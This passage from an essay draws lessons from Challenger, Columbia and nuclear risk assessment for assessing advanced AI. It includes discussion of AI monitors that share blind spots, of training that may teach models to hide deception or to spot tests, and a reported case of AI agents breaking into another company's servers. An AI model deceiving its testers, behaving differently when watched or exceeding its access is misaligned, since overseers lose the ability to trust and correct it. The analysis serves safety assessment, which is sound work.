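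Anthropic has since moved in this direction. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's, and that other evaluators would include SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It also signed a White House accord in which AI developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The METR team's access resembles the second level of assurance more than the first. But Anthropic chose the evaluators, and its redactions the following month show that it still controls much of what they can publish.

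## Telling decision makers about uncertain risks

The people who decide whether to launch, build or release something rarely read the full assessment. They see a few charts, a slide or a summary, which must leave out most of the analysis. In three well-documented cases, the uncertainty did not reach the decision makers.

### The charts shown the night before Challenger

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected 26 to 29°F (about −3 to −2°C) for Challenger's launch the next morning. Engineers at Morton Thiokol suspected that cold stiffened the rubber O-rings in the booster joints. On a flight in January 1985, when the rings were at an estimated 53°F (12°C), hot gas had blown past two of them and left the grease behind them "black just like coal". The engineers had also tested a ring by placing it between two metal plates and moving the plates slightly apart. The ring kept its seal at 100°F,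 but lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F. A booster joint has to seal in a fraction of a second.

That evening they faxed 13 charts to NASA, some of them handwritten, and explained them by telephone. The charts gave O-ring temperatures for only two of the 24 earlier flights. Someone on the line pointed out that gas had leaked on both, even though the warmer one was at 75°F, which seemed to refute the link with cold. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who had examined the rings from both flights, replied that the colder flight had leaked far more. When NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

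According to testimony before the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against any launch below 53°F. One NASA official said he was appalled, and another objected that the company was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about 30. One of them told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the managers then approved the launch while admitting that the evidence was inconclusive. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," Lund testified. Richard Feynman pointed out that such a proof would have been wrong, because five of the seals held. The evidence could show only that the danger had grown by an unknown amount, and the people on the call had no agreed way to act on such evidence.

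Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that a single graph of damage against temperature for all flights would have stopped the Challenger launch. The managers had looked only at flights with damaged O-rings, which were spread across the temperature range. When the presidential commission on the accident included the undamaged flights, it found damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300.

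Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Boisjoly, reply that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's graph because Boisjoly had asked for the launch temperatures in September 1985 and never received them. They add that the graph mixes air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, which differed by 11°F on the January 1985 flight. Its damage scores also include all kinds of damage, although the engineers mainly feared gas getting past a seal. Above all, the engineers did recommend against the launch, and their managers overruled them.

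This is a good defence against the charge of incompetence, though Robison and colleagues accept that the presentation could have been better. The plate test gave the engineers one strong piece of evidence that did not depend on flight records. They could also have made a chart showing that they did not know the temperature on 22 of 24 flights, since that was a reason to wait a day and find out.

Neither the warning nor the argument about it reached the two most senior officials in the launch decision, Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore. At about 11.30 that night, Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, told Aldrich that bad weather at sea might cost NASA some of the boosters' parachutes. He didn't mention the O-rings because he considered that matter resolved at his own level. General Donald Kutyna, a member of the commission, compared this to arguing for two hours about whether an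 airliner's wing would fall off and then not telling the pilot.

### The slide about Columbia

In January 2003, engineers had to judge how badly a piece of foam had damaged the space shuttle Columbia during its launch. NASA had refused them photographs of the shuttle in orbit, so they relied on a computer model called Crater. The model was based on tests with pieces of foam of about 3 cubic inches. The engineers estimated that the piece that hit Columbia was 1,920 cubic inches, which is 640 times as large, though later analysis put it at 400 times. The people running the model were also new to it, and nobody consulted the more experienced team in California that had run it before.

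Their main slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", meaning that Crater had predicted more damage than the tests produced. This was true for small pieces. The slide gave the difference in size at the very bottom, under a statement that the flight condition was "significantly outside of test database". It used "significant" or "significantly" five times without defining either. Tufte suggested "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" as a more accurate title, in a critique that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board printed in its report.

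The engineers' briefing took 40 minutes, but the mission's managers heard only a three-minute summary of it. They concluded that the foam did not endanger the flight and did not investigate further.

A better slide might not have changed this. Recordings show that the meetings' leader hurried towards a conclusion she had already reached, and emails describing other engineers' worries never got to her team. Still, the format made the doubts easier to miss. A list of fragments lets an author put "conservatism" and "outside of test database" on the same page without explaining how both can be true. The contradiction would have been hard to overlook in a written paragraph, like those in the letters that Naval Reactors requires.

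### The summary of the Reactor Safety Study

The executive summary of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) is 12 pages long and far easier to follow than the full report. It said that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteor was, and that someone living near a reactor had a 1 in 5 billion chance each year of dying in an accident there.

The summary's graphs counted only people who would die soon after an accident. This was explained in a footnote, and the cancers appeared in a separate table several pages later. For an accident with a probability of one in a million per reactor-year, the summary's figures imply fewer than ten early deaths, but the table gives 170 extra cancers a year, or about 5,000 if that rate lasted 30 years. The uncertainty in the probabilities was given in small notes under the graphs.

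The commission's press release repeated the comparisons and praised the study as "soundly based and impressive". The government had begun the study to help Congress decide the future of the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what nuclear companies must pay after an accident. Congress renewed the act two months after the study appeared, though it might well have done so without the study.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the summary "a poor description of the contents of the report". They also found that the study team had evaded some valid criticisms of the draft. The commission accepted these findings in January 1979. In a policy statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress, it withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the summary. Staff could distribute the study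 only with the critics' report attached. They could still use the study's figures to compare designs, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision.

Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* defended the study, concluding that its estimates were probably 12 times too high, and at most about four times too low. The record since then does not support the first figure. If the true rate of meltdowns had been a twelfth of the study's, we would expect about 0.1 accidents with a melted core worldwide by now, but there have been three. Even this defence found the study's error bars too small by a factor of 13. The summary deserves credit for leaving the question of acceptable risk to society.

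Its confident tone did lasting damage to the method's reputation. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a television programme broadcast days after the withdrawal, told viewers that some of the government's reassurance about nuclear safety had been unfounded. Few viewers would have learned from it that the reviewers wanted regulators to use more risk assessment.

### Numbers beside words

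In 1951, American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who helped write the estimate, meant a probability of about 65%. When he asked his colleagues what they had meant by the phrase, which they had all approved, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Words are even less reliable for conveying small probabilities. In 2004, Peter Knapp and colleagues told heart patients that their medicine could cause inflammation of the pancreas. Patients who read that this side effect was "rare" put the chance at 18% on average. Those who read the true figure, 0.04%, gave an average of 2.1%, which was much closer but still about 50 times too high.

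David Budescu and colleagues tested sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) on people in 24 countries. The panel publishes a table that gives each of its phrases a range of probabilities, but readers still took the phrases to mean something closer to 50% than the authors intended. They understood the sentences better when the range appeared beside the words each time. A table at the back is therefore a poor substitute, especially as professions define the same words differently:

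| Phrase | IPCC | US intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |

Neither scale suits industrial accidents. The IPCC's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers every probability from 0 to 1%. An accident at the hypothetical water plant would fall into this category both before and after the repair, although the plant meets the limit only after the repair.

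Many officials fear that the public will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Giving a numerical range around an estimate reduced trust only slightly, while a vague verbal warning that the figure was uncertain reduced it more. The experiments used subjects such as unemployment and migration, so they can't show how people would react to a range for the risk of a disaster.

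### Separating likelihood from confidence

A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and we can be very confident of that figure. An expert might also give a 50% chance that a new AI system will pass a certain test next year, but base that estimate on hardly any evidence. One more day of research could change the expert's estimate, but not the figure for the coin.

The IPCC rates confidence separately from likelihood, from very low to very high, according to how much good evidence there is and how far it agrees. American intelligence analysts must put the two in separate sentences, because readers easily take "high confidence" to mean "very likely". Lewis and colleagues similarly expressed more confidence in the Reactor Safety Study's method than in its numbers.

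Decision makers also need to see the risk before and after any protective measures. In the essay MIRI published, the former ExxonMobil engineer explains that mature industries report the inherent risk if nobody acts, the proposed actions, and the residual risk together. The difference between the two risks is how much the spending would reduce the risk.

Inherent risk also shows how much depends on the barriers. Without them, the water plant's AI agent would send overdosed water to the town about once every two years. A board told only that the risk is "about 1 in 29,000 a year" would not realise that this figure depends on the barriers reducing the risk about 14,000-fold for as long as the agent runs.

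### How a risk matrix can rank risks wrongly

A company with hundreds of hazards often plots them on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Colours from green to red show which cells need attention. Managers can read the grid at a glance, but it gives every hazard in a cell the same rating.

Suppose a risk matrix rates a yearly probability above 1 in 100 as high, and one between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 as medium. It also rates accidents with 10 to 100 deaths as medium severity.

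| Hazard | Yearly probability | Deaths | Position on the matrix | Average deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank fire | 1 in 90 | 11 | High likelihood, medium severity | 0.12 |
| Gas leak | 1 in 110 | 90 | Medium likelihood, medium severity | 0.82 |

The matrix ranks the fire above the gas leak, although the leak would kill nearly seven times as many people on average. A manager who thinks large accidents deserve extra weight would disagree with this ranking even more strongly.

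In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox showed that such reversals are a general problem. They are worst when frequent hazards are mild and rare ones severe, which is common in industry. A matrix can then do worse than ranking hazards at random. Wide cells also hide progress, since a repair that cuts a risk from 1 in 110 to 1 in 900 leaves it in the same cell. Anyone can also turn a red hazard yellow by splitting it into several smaller ones and plotting each separately.

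Cox advised caution in using risk matrices but did not call for a ban. A matrix is a reasonable way to sort a long list of hazards, but the board should see separate numerical estimates for each hazard serious enough to be reported to it.

### When no probability is defensible

Sometimes the evidence can't support even a rough probability. Lewis and colleagues recommended that analysts then state the limits of knowledge "without pressure to quantify". This is honest, but the decision maker still has to choose. Specialists in what they call deep uncertainty suggest testing each plan against many possible futures and looking for one that does tolerably well in most of them, rather than predicting the future and picking the best plan for it.

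Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, tested a southern California water agency's long-term plan against 200 scenarios that combined different climates, costs and supplies. The plan became much too expensive in more than half of them, mainly where the climate grew drier and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency could then watch for these conditions and prepare extra measures in case they appeared, without anyone having to agree on the probability of a drier climate.

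A small example shows how this can narrow a dispute. Suppose a regulator must decide whether 1,000 water plants may use the same AI agent. The worry is that one bad update could reach all of them at once, and experts can't agree how likely that is. The gains and losses, in millions of pounds, are invented:

| Option | No bad update | Bad update |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everywhere | +100 | −2,000 |
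| Approve a few plants first | +60 | −40 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

Approving the update everywhere has the best average result only if the chance that it is bad is below 2%, and refusing it is best only if that chance is above 60%. An expert who puts the chance at 5% and one who puts it at 50% can therefore both support starting with a few plants.

The weakness is that someone has to choose the scenarios and put values on the outcomes. A developer could leave out the worst case, or a critic could exaggerate it, so the regulator should ask both sides to add scenarios before anyone calculates the results.

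### Rickover on paper reactors

Optimistic proposals are another problem for decision makers, because a design that nobody has built has no record of failures. Hyman Rickover described this problem in a letter dated 5 June 1953, days after the prototype of his first submarine reactor began to produce power. *Academic vs. Practical Decisions in Process/Reactor Safety* (Paradies, 2026) reprints the letter as advice for executives in several industries, including AI.

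Rickover wrote that decision makers hear more about "academic" reactors, which nobody is building yet, than about practical ones. Designers of academic reactors have more time to write reports and don't know what will go wrong, while people who build real reactors "speak less and worry more". He described an academic reactor as simple, small, cheap, light, quick to build, suitable for almost any purpose and in need of very little development. A practical reactor is large, heavy, complicated, expensive and behind schedule, and its builders are struggling with apparently trivial problems such as corrosion.

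In his example, a typical paper design assumed that each ton of fuel would yield 10,000 megawatt-days of energy before it had to be replaced, but no real fuel of that type had passed 4,000. The design also relied on a metal coating to protect the uranium in water at 600°F, when eight years of work had not produced one that was really satisfactory at 200°F. For any proposal, a decision maker without technical training can ask for the best result anyone has achieved in practice and compare it with the one the plan needs.

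Rickover had a stake in the comparison, since the paper reactors competed with his own for money and attention. Every practical reactor also began on paper, and plenty of late, expensive projects are bad. His test is better at exposing missing evidence than at choosing between designs. It applies equally to safety measures. A developer who promises to monitor an AI agent should be able to say how many real mistakes the monitor has caught and how many it has missed.

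### A brief for the water plant

The utility's board needs about half a page. It might read:

> **For decision: letting an AI agent set the chlorine dose.** We ask the board to approve the agent only if we first connect the downstream chlorine sensor directly to the shut-off valve. The danger is that the town drinks over-chlorinated water, and our limit for this is 10 times in 100,000 years. We estimate that it would happen about 26 times in 100,000 years with the present design (plausible range 5 to 50), which fails the limit, and about 3.5 times with the separate sensor (plausible range 0.7 to 7), which meets it. Our confidence is moderate, because we have tested the pump limit thoroughly but the agent's trial was short. The assumption that matters most is that once an overdose gets past the pump limit, a shared fault defeats both the operator and the valve only 0.5% of the time. This figure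 is our judgement and not a measurement, and if it were above 1.8%, the plant would fail the limit. The control-room supervisor would approve the agent only with monthly drills, because she expects operators to lose the skill of setting the dose by hand. If they never caught an overdose, it would reach the town about 12.5 times in 100,000 years even with the sensor, which fails the limit. The board's options today are to approve the agent with the sensor, approve it with the sensor and drills, approve it as proposed, or refuse it and keep setting the dose by hand. We will return in a year, or sooner if the developer changes the agent.

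The ranges reflect only the agent's rate of mistakes, so the brief states the shared fault separately. It also gives each risk both as "1 in" a number and out of 100,000, because people find "1 in 3,900" and "1 in 29,000" harder to compare than two figures out of the same total. The supervisor should write the dissenting paragraph herself. A colleague who has not worked on the project could then read the draft and explain the risk back to the people who wrote it. If the colleague leaves out the shared fault, the board probably will too.

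### How AI risk reaches governments and boards

The International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives governments a common reference. Its second edition, published in February 2026, describes uncertainty far more openly than the summary of the Reactor Safety Study did. It separates findings from disputes, lists gaps in the evidence and notes that experts disagree widely about how likely people are to lose control of AI.

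But the report puts no probability on that danger, so a minister can't tell whether "could happen" means 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. That is understandable, since the worried and sceptical forecasters were still far apart after eight weeks of debate. The report could still give the range of estimates and explain why the two camps disagree. It also deliberately makes no policy recommendations, so someone else has to turn its findings into options. And a yearly report goes out of date quickly in this field, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers five months after the second edition appeared.

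Information about particular models comes mainly from their developers. California requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. These summaries carry the same danger as the nuclear summary, because most readers will never see the full assessment and the company writing the summary wants to release the model.

In December 2025, the engineer in MIRI's essay knew of no major AI company that had published anything like a concrete estimate of the residual risk from its work. Anthropic's Risk Reports, which began two months later, rate that risk in words, not numbers. They pass some of the other tests, since the August report states separately how confident Anthropic is in one rating and discusses what would happen if the report's central claim were wrong.

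The August report calls a severe hidden fault in a model "very unlikely" and safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose one reader takes this to mean a 1% chance of a fault and a 30% chance that the safeguards fail. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.3%. Another reader who takes the same words to mean 10% and 50% gets 5%, about 17 times as much. Anthropic may have meant a much smaller chance, but neither reader can tell.

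A single figure would not necessarily be better. Kroll and colleagues warn that people who accept a claimed low probability of failure, especially from the manufacturer, gain a false sense of control. A developer with little evidence should give a wide range, say which assumption would change the rating, and report who disagrees. Readers now often have to look outside the developer's report to find the disagreement. For example, METR's doubts about Anthropic's early warning threshold appeared in a separate review, so an official who read only the company's report could miss them, much as Aldrich missed the objection about the O-rings.

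## Deciding which methods carry over to advanced AI

The older industries developed their safety methods for machines whose makers could say what every part was supposed to do. Nobody can yet do this for a general-purpose AI model. Some researchers conclude that developers should try harder to write down what each part is supposed to do. Others think the methods depend on an understanding of the machine that AI developers don't have.

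### Achiam's specification and Byrnes's reply

In 2021 Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote on Twitter that AI would become safe if its developers adopted the practices of other engineering fields. He counted himself among the people who fear an AI catastrophe, but called their rejection of those practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" that very smart people had ever made. A year later he called for a specification as a first step. It would set out, over hundreds of pages, how an AI system should behave in each use and how much error is acceptable.

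Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and one of the people Achiam was arguing with, replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical AI that can do almost anything a capable person can. Byrnes had spent about six years as a physicist at an engineering firm where his colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere.

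He says such teams first establish exactly what the device must do and what heat, vibration and radiation it must survive. They then build mathematical models that predict its performance from the tolerances of its parts, and compare the predictions with measurements from many tests. They don't consider a pass sufficient, because if a part passes but gives a reading that the models did not predict, the models have left something out.

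Byrnes thinks the first step, writing a specification, already fails for AGI. A sensor's specification can require a measurement every few milliseconds, within a stated margin of error. But an AI might be asked to build an enormously valuable company, as Jeff Bezos did. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have given him instructions for running a modern cloud-computing business, because nobody had invented one. A specification detailed enough to judge such an AI's decisions would have to describe its inventions before it made them.

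Byrnes nevertheless thinks that AGI needs the same rigour. His colleagues could not test their instrument inside the sun's atmosphere, so it had to work the first time, and it did. AI systems will likewise have to behave well the first time they have the chance to take irreversible control of the world. Byrnes regards the engineers' practices as the bare minimum for such a situation. He doesn't know how to apply them to AGI, but guesses that the specification would have to describe an AI's motives instead of its actions. He adds that the companies building AI have neither the time nor the culture for this work.

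The two men therefore agree about the standard but disagree about whether a long document would help anyone reach it. Whether it would help depends partly on the system. One reader of the post pointed out that much of the safety work on products like ChatGPT already consists of writing a huge specification, which covers requests for bioweapons, medical advice and much else. Testers can use the specification to decide what to check, but they can't use it to predict from the design whether the product will comply, as Byrnes's firm did with its models.

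### Working without a full specification

A safety engineer might reply that people only have to specify what an AI must not do, not everything it should do. STPA starts this way, with a list of losses and the hazards that lead to them, and another reader of the post recommended it for that reason. Byrnes had anticipated the objection. He argues that an AI that follows only the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list is, and that for an AI that follows the spirit, a single line such as "don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages. He thinks nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably does either.

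This reply assumes that the AI itself has to obey the rule. At the invented water plant, a limit on the pump and a separately wired valve keep excess chlorine out of the town's water, regardless of the agent's goals. This works because a sensor can measure chlorine and the agent can't alter the wiring. A company whose agent negotiates contracts has no comparable sensor for fraud. Prohibitions are therefore most useful where the harm is physical and measurable, and least useful in the inventive work that Byrnes has in mind.

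Another suggestion is to make AI extremely reliable at narrow tasks, such as resisting a certain kind of attack 99.99% of the time. Good brakes make a car safer even though car makers can't solve every problem that traffic causes. Byrnes answers that reliability in one setting is different from robustness, the ability to keep working when the setting changes. A car could be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and useless in cold rain. Language models behave well in most ordinary conversations, but years of work had not produced one that nobody could trick into breaking its rules.

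The nuclear industry's plans for AI suggest how to safely use a system that is reliable only under narrow conditions. The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* describes an exercise in which participants proposed tight boundaries to keep an AI tool within the conditions it was trained on, along with independent checks of its data. When they considered using AI to justify running a plant closer to its limits, they insisted on several barriers of different kinds. A plant operator can apply such boundaries to a tool that reads pump vibrations, but they would remove most of the value of an agent bought to handle unfamiliar problems.

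Another proposal is to build a reliable system from unreliable AIs, as engineers do with computer networks. A company could run thousands of AIs and have them check each other, so that a few bad ones would do little harm. If three AI monitors each miss 1 dangerous action in 100, and their failures are independent, together they would miss one in a million. But if they are copies of one model, and half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, they will miss at least 1 in 200, which is 5,000 times as many. A mix of different models, ordinary software and human reviewers would work better, though models trained on similar data may still share blind spots.

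### AI as an ordinary complex system

Kroll and colleagues argue that safety doesn't have to be reinvented for AI. They say developers' belief that AI is new has led them to abandon requirements engineering, the older discipline of writing down what software must do and checking that it does. Complex machines also behaved strangely before AI. On one space shuttle mission, a crack in a circuit turned a diode into a capacitor, and each control computer then interpreted the same sensors differently.

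In their view, the neglected lessons are mostly about organisations. When Boeing added a new control system to its 737 MAX airliner, it told regulators that the system had already worked well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal crashes followed. An AI developer makes a similar mistake if it treats a good benchmark score as evidence that a model is safe in a hospital. One health system used an algorithm that measured illness by past spending to find the patients who most needed extra care. Less had been spent on Black patients than on other patients with the same conditions, so the algorithm underestimated their needs, although its developers had been worried about bias.

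Kroll and colleagues also cite Silicon Valley Bank, where risk staff ran a test that showed the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later. They conclude that permission to raise a concern achieves little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand which concerns will stop the work. An AI company, for example, might have a rule that training halts without a meeting whenever the monitoring system is down.

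A report on the website of Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation recommends examining the whole system that contains an AI before analysing the hazards of the AI itself. It also notes that the technology is still relatively immature.

These lessons are convincing for AI already in use, and a company can apply them without understanding how a neural network works. But Kroll and colleagues explicitly decline to discuss risks from hypothetical future AI, and Byrnes writes only about those risks, so neither argument refutes the other. Kroll and colleagues' historical comparison is also weakest where an AI can respond to the people checking it, because the crack in the shuttle's circuit could not learn which readings would satisfy an inspector.

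### Conditions that nobody has tested

Engineers can rely on trial and error if each failure is small and the next version resembles the last. Some people expect AI to improve gradually enough for this to work. Byrnes argues that however gradually AI improves, the gap between a safe test and the real world will be enormous at some point. A test of one AI in a sealed environment can't reproduce a world in which millions of very capable AIs exchange ideas and invent technologies. He compares the problem to the fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Testing bombs at a tenth and then a fifth of full power would not show that the full-sized bomb was safe.

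The comparison is strongest for dangers that appear suddenly above some threshold. Many AI failures have given warnings at lower levels of ability. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers and caused no known injuries. Developers can learn from such events, as nuclear regulators learn from near misses, but not how a system will behave once it has an opportunity that none of its predecessors had. To predict that, they need a theory that has proved accurate in the cases they can test. The physicists who worried about the atmosphere and the team that built the solar instrument each had such a theory, but AI developers have none of comparable accuracy.

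### Failures that training can hide

Rogero, the former ExxonMobil engineer who wrote the essay that MIRI published in December 2025, uses a distinction from his old job between evident and hidden failures. An evident failure, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, becomes apparent in normal use, but a hidden failure, such as a flat spare tyre in the boot, does not. Refinery engineers worry about hidden failures because they often affect equipment that matters only in an emergency, such as the valve that cuts off fuel to a faulty furnace.

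Engineers deal with hidden failures by testing equipment regularly. If a valve fails at random an average of λ times a year, and staff test it every T years and repair any fault they find, it is out of action for about λT/2 of the time. A valve that fails on average once in 50 years and is tested yearly is broken, without anyone knowing, about 1% of the time. Monthly tests reduce that to less than 0.1%.

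The formula assumes that the test reveals the fault. Rogero fears that AI training can make this assumption false. Developers sometimes place a model in a simulated situation where it could gain by deceiving them. If the model deceives them, they have found an evident failure. The obvious next step is to train the model until it stops, but this training rewards it for passing the test, whether it has become honest or better at hiding its deception.

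Suppose a model deceives its testers in 50 out of 1,000 such situations, and in none of them after further training. By the rule of three, the true rate should be below 0.3%. This holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports that David Robinson, a former member of OpenAI's safety team, warned that models are getting better at detecting tests and might behave differently in real use.

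Developers can keep some tests out of training and use them only as checks, much as a refinery inspector might arrive unannounced. This helps, but a developer who keeps retraining until the model passes the reserved tests is still selecting for a model that passes them. Investigators also need evidence from outside staged tests, such as records of real use, and must look for the fault inside the model as well as in its behaviour. Rogero's argument means that a clean result is weaker evidence after training that may have hidden the fault instead of curing it, though it doesn't establish how often this happens.

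### Speed and competition

A reactor designer can use decades of experience because new naval reactors resemble old ones. A new naval reactor plant also takes many years to develop. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches during three and a half years at OpenAI, an average of at least one launch every three and a half months.

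A new design can also weaken a safeguard that worked on the old one. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) covered reports that OpenAI's Astra model used a more efficient design. Safety specialists worried that it could make a model's reasoning harder to read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard. He argued that even if OpenAI went no further in this direction, others might. His request for "thoughtful technical specifications" is narrower than Achiam's and probably more achievable, because it concerns one property of a model that researchers can test.

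A company that is more careful than its competitors may lose customers to them. An engineer who had worked on large cloud systems commented on Byrnes's post that the cost of improving a system rises steeply once it works about 99.9% of the time. Each further improvement also means fewer features, slower changes and closer supervision. Pachocki wrote, in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted, that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes in the seriousness of the stakes.

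In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for frontier development to slow down, and his rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him. The White House adviser David Sacks accused OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting to suspend competition law so they could form a cartel. He added that any company frightened by its own models was free to slow down without permission, according to RT's *Trump rejects AI giants’ warnings of existential threat* (2026).

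Sacks is right that a company can act alone. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI shelved a launch of Astra about three weeks later because the model had failed the company's safety tests. Anthropic's pause of November 2026 is another example, but both decisions concerned particular releases. Methods that take years to apply would need either a rule that binds every competitor or a company willing to fall far behind.

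### The nuclear comparison in public debate

Robinson resigned from OpenAI and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He objected to "iterative deployment", the company's practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and then strengthening the safeguards. He wrote that this approach, by its nature, "guarantees periodic failures". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) also quotes his warning that the failures grow as systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and airlines. Japan Today quotes him as saying they need layers of safeguards so that an inevitable human error "does not open a door to disaster".

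*OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, from the Chinese outlet 新智元, also reports that Robinson had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or reactors from melting down. He described a training run in which the monitoring system raised an alarm but did not stop the model, and a person ended the run two and a half hours later. A power reactor's protection system, by contrast, shuts the reactor down automatically when a critical reading passes its limit, and people then decide whether to restart it. An AI company could copy that arrangement without solving any of the deeper problems, though it would have to accept some false alarms.

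Robinson recommended borrowing more from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which a company could start doing by hiring people from them. A second, much harder recommendation was to develop a new science that ensures models make safe choices when nobody is watching, and to do so before building much more capable systems. This science is close to the understanding that Byrnes finds missing, and nobody knows how long it would take to develop. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary.

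In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, published later in October, Akhil Bhardwaj argues that AI companies are hostages of one another and could regulate themselves together, as the nuclear industry did. The phrase "hostages of one another" recalls Joseph Rees's description of the power companies behind INPO, which feared that one accident could close all their plants.

AI companies are hostages in a second sense, which has the opposite effect. Bhardwaj notes that when one company is reckless, its rivals may feel compelled to follow. Nuclear companies had little reason to copy a careless neighbour, because most sold electricity in separate territories and did not compete for customers. They also had a government regulator that could close their plants. The commitments AI companies made at the White House that autumn, which included internal controls and outside analysts,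 were voluntary.

Even in the nuclear industry, several start-ups are reluctant to join INPO, Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. The demand for faster construction comes partly from AI. AI companies hope to obtain an extra 5 to 50 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2028, according to AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025). A large conventional reactor produces about one gigawatt at most, and nuclear projects often take 10 to 20 years.

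In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) says she thinks nuclear comparisons are leading AI policy astray. She objects mainly to comparisons with nuclear weapons, which now appear throughout government rhetoric. In 2024, for example, a commission advising Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI. She finds the comparison useful in one respect, because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person enormous power. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But unlike the direct harm from a weapon, much of the harm from a model would come later, from people who misuse it.

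Her criticism applies to a large body of work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Earlier, Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* criticised proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, arguing that the parallel was distorting the debate about regulation.

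Gibbons and Robinson disagree less than the headlines suggest. Weapons comparisons are about who may build or use a technology, and reactor comparisons are about how its operator prevents accidents, so someone can reject a new Manhattan Project and still want an automatic shutdown. But her point about misuse limits the reactor comparison, because a power company operates its own reactor, while an AI developer releases its product to millions of people. Barriers like those at a nuclear plant are therefore better suited to training runs and agents inside the company than to a model that anyone can download and alter.

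### Which practices an assessor can use

An assessor can sort the older practices by what each one requires. Written dissent works wherever people are free to disagree, but assessors can measure a failure rate only if the system stays the same for long enough. The table applies to frontier AI in general. More of these practices could work for a narrow system with a fixed task, like the agent at the water plant.

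| Practice | Use for frontier AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A named person responsible for each decision, with dissent in writing | Usable now | It requires no theory of how the model works |
| Rules, agreed in advance, for stopping work | Usable now | Staff can observe the trigger, such as a failed monitor |
| Reports of near misses without blame | Usable now | They reveal new hazards even when nobody can calculate how close a disaster was |
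| STPA and similar searches for hazards | Usable now | Analysts can study a particular deployment without predicting everything the model will do |
| Physical or software limits outside the AI's control | Usable now for measurable harms | They work whatever the AI's motives, provided it can't alter them |
| Defence in depth | Needs adaptation | Barriers may share a model, data or blind spot, and a capable AI may look for gaps |
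| Probabilistic risk assessment | Needs adaptation | It can compare safeguards, but the total depends on guesses and hidden links |
| Safety cases | Need adaptation | Each update can invalidate the evidence, and tests alone are too weak |
| Regular tests for hidden failures | Need adaptation | Developers must keep some tests out of training, and models may still recognise them |
| Inspection by other companies | Needs adaptation | Rivals gain from secrecy and speed, so a regulator may have to compel them |
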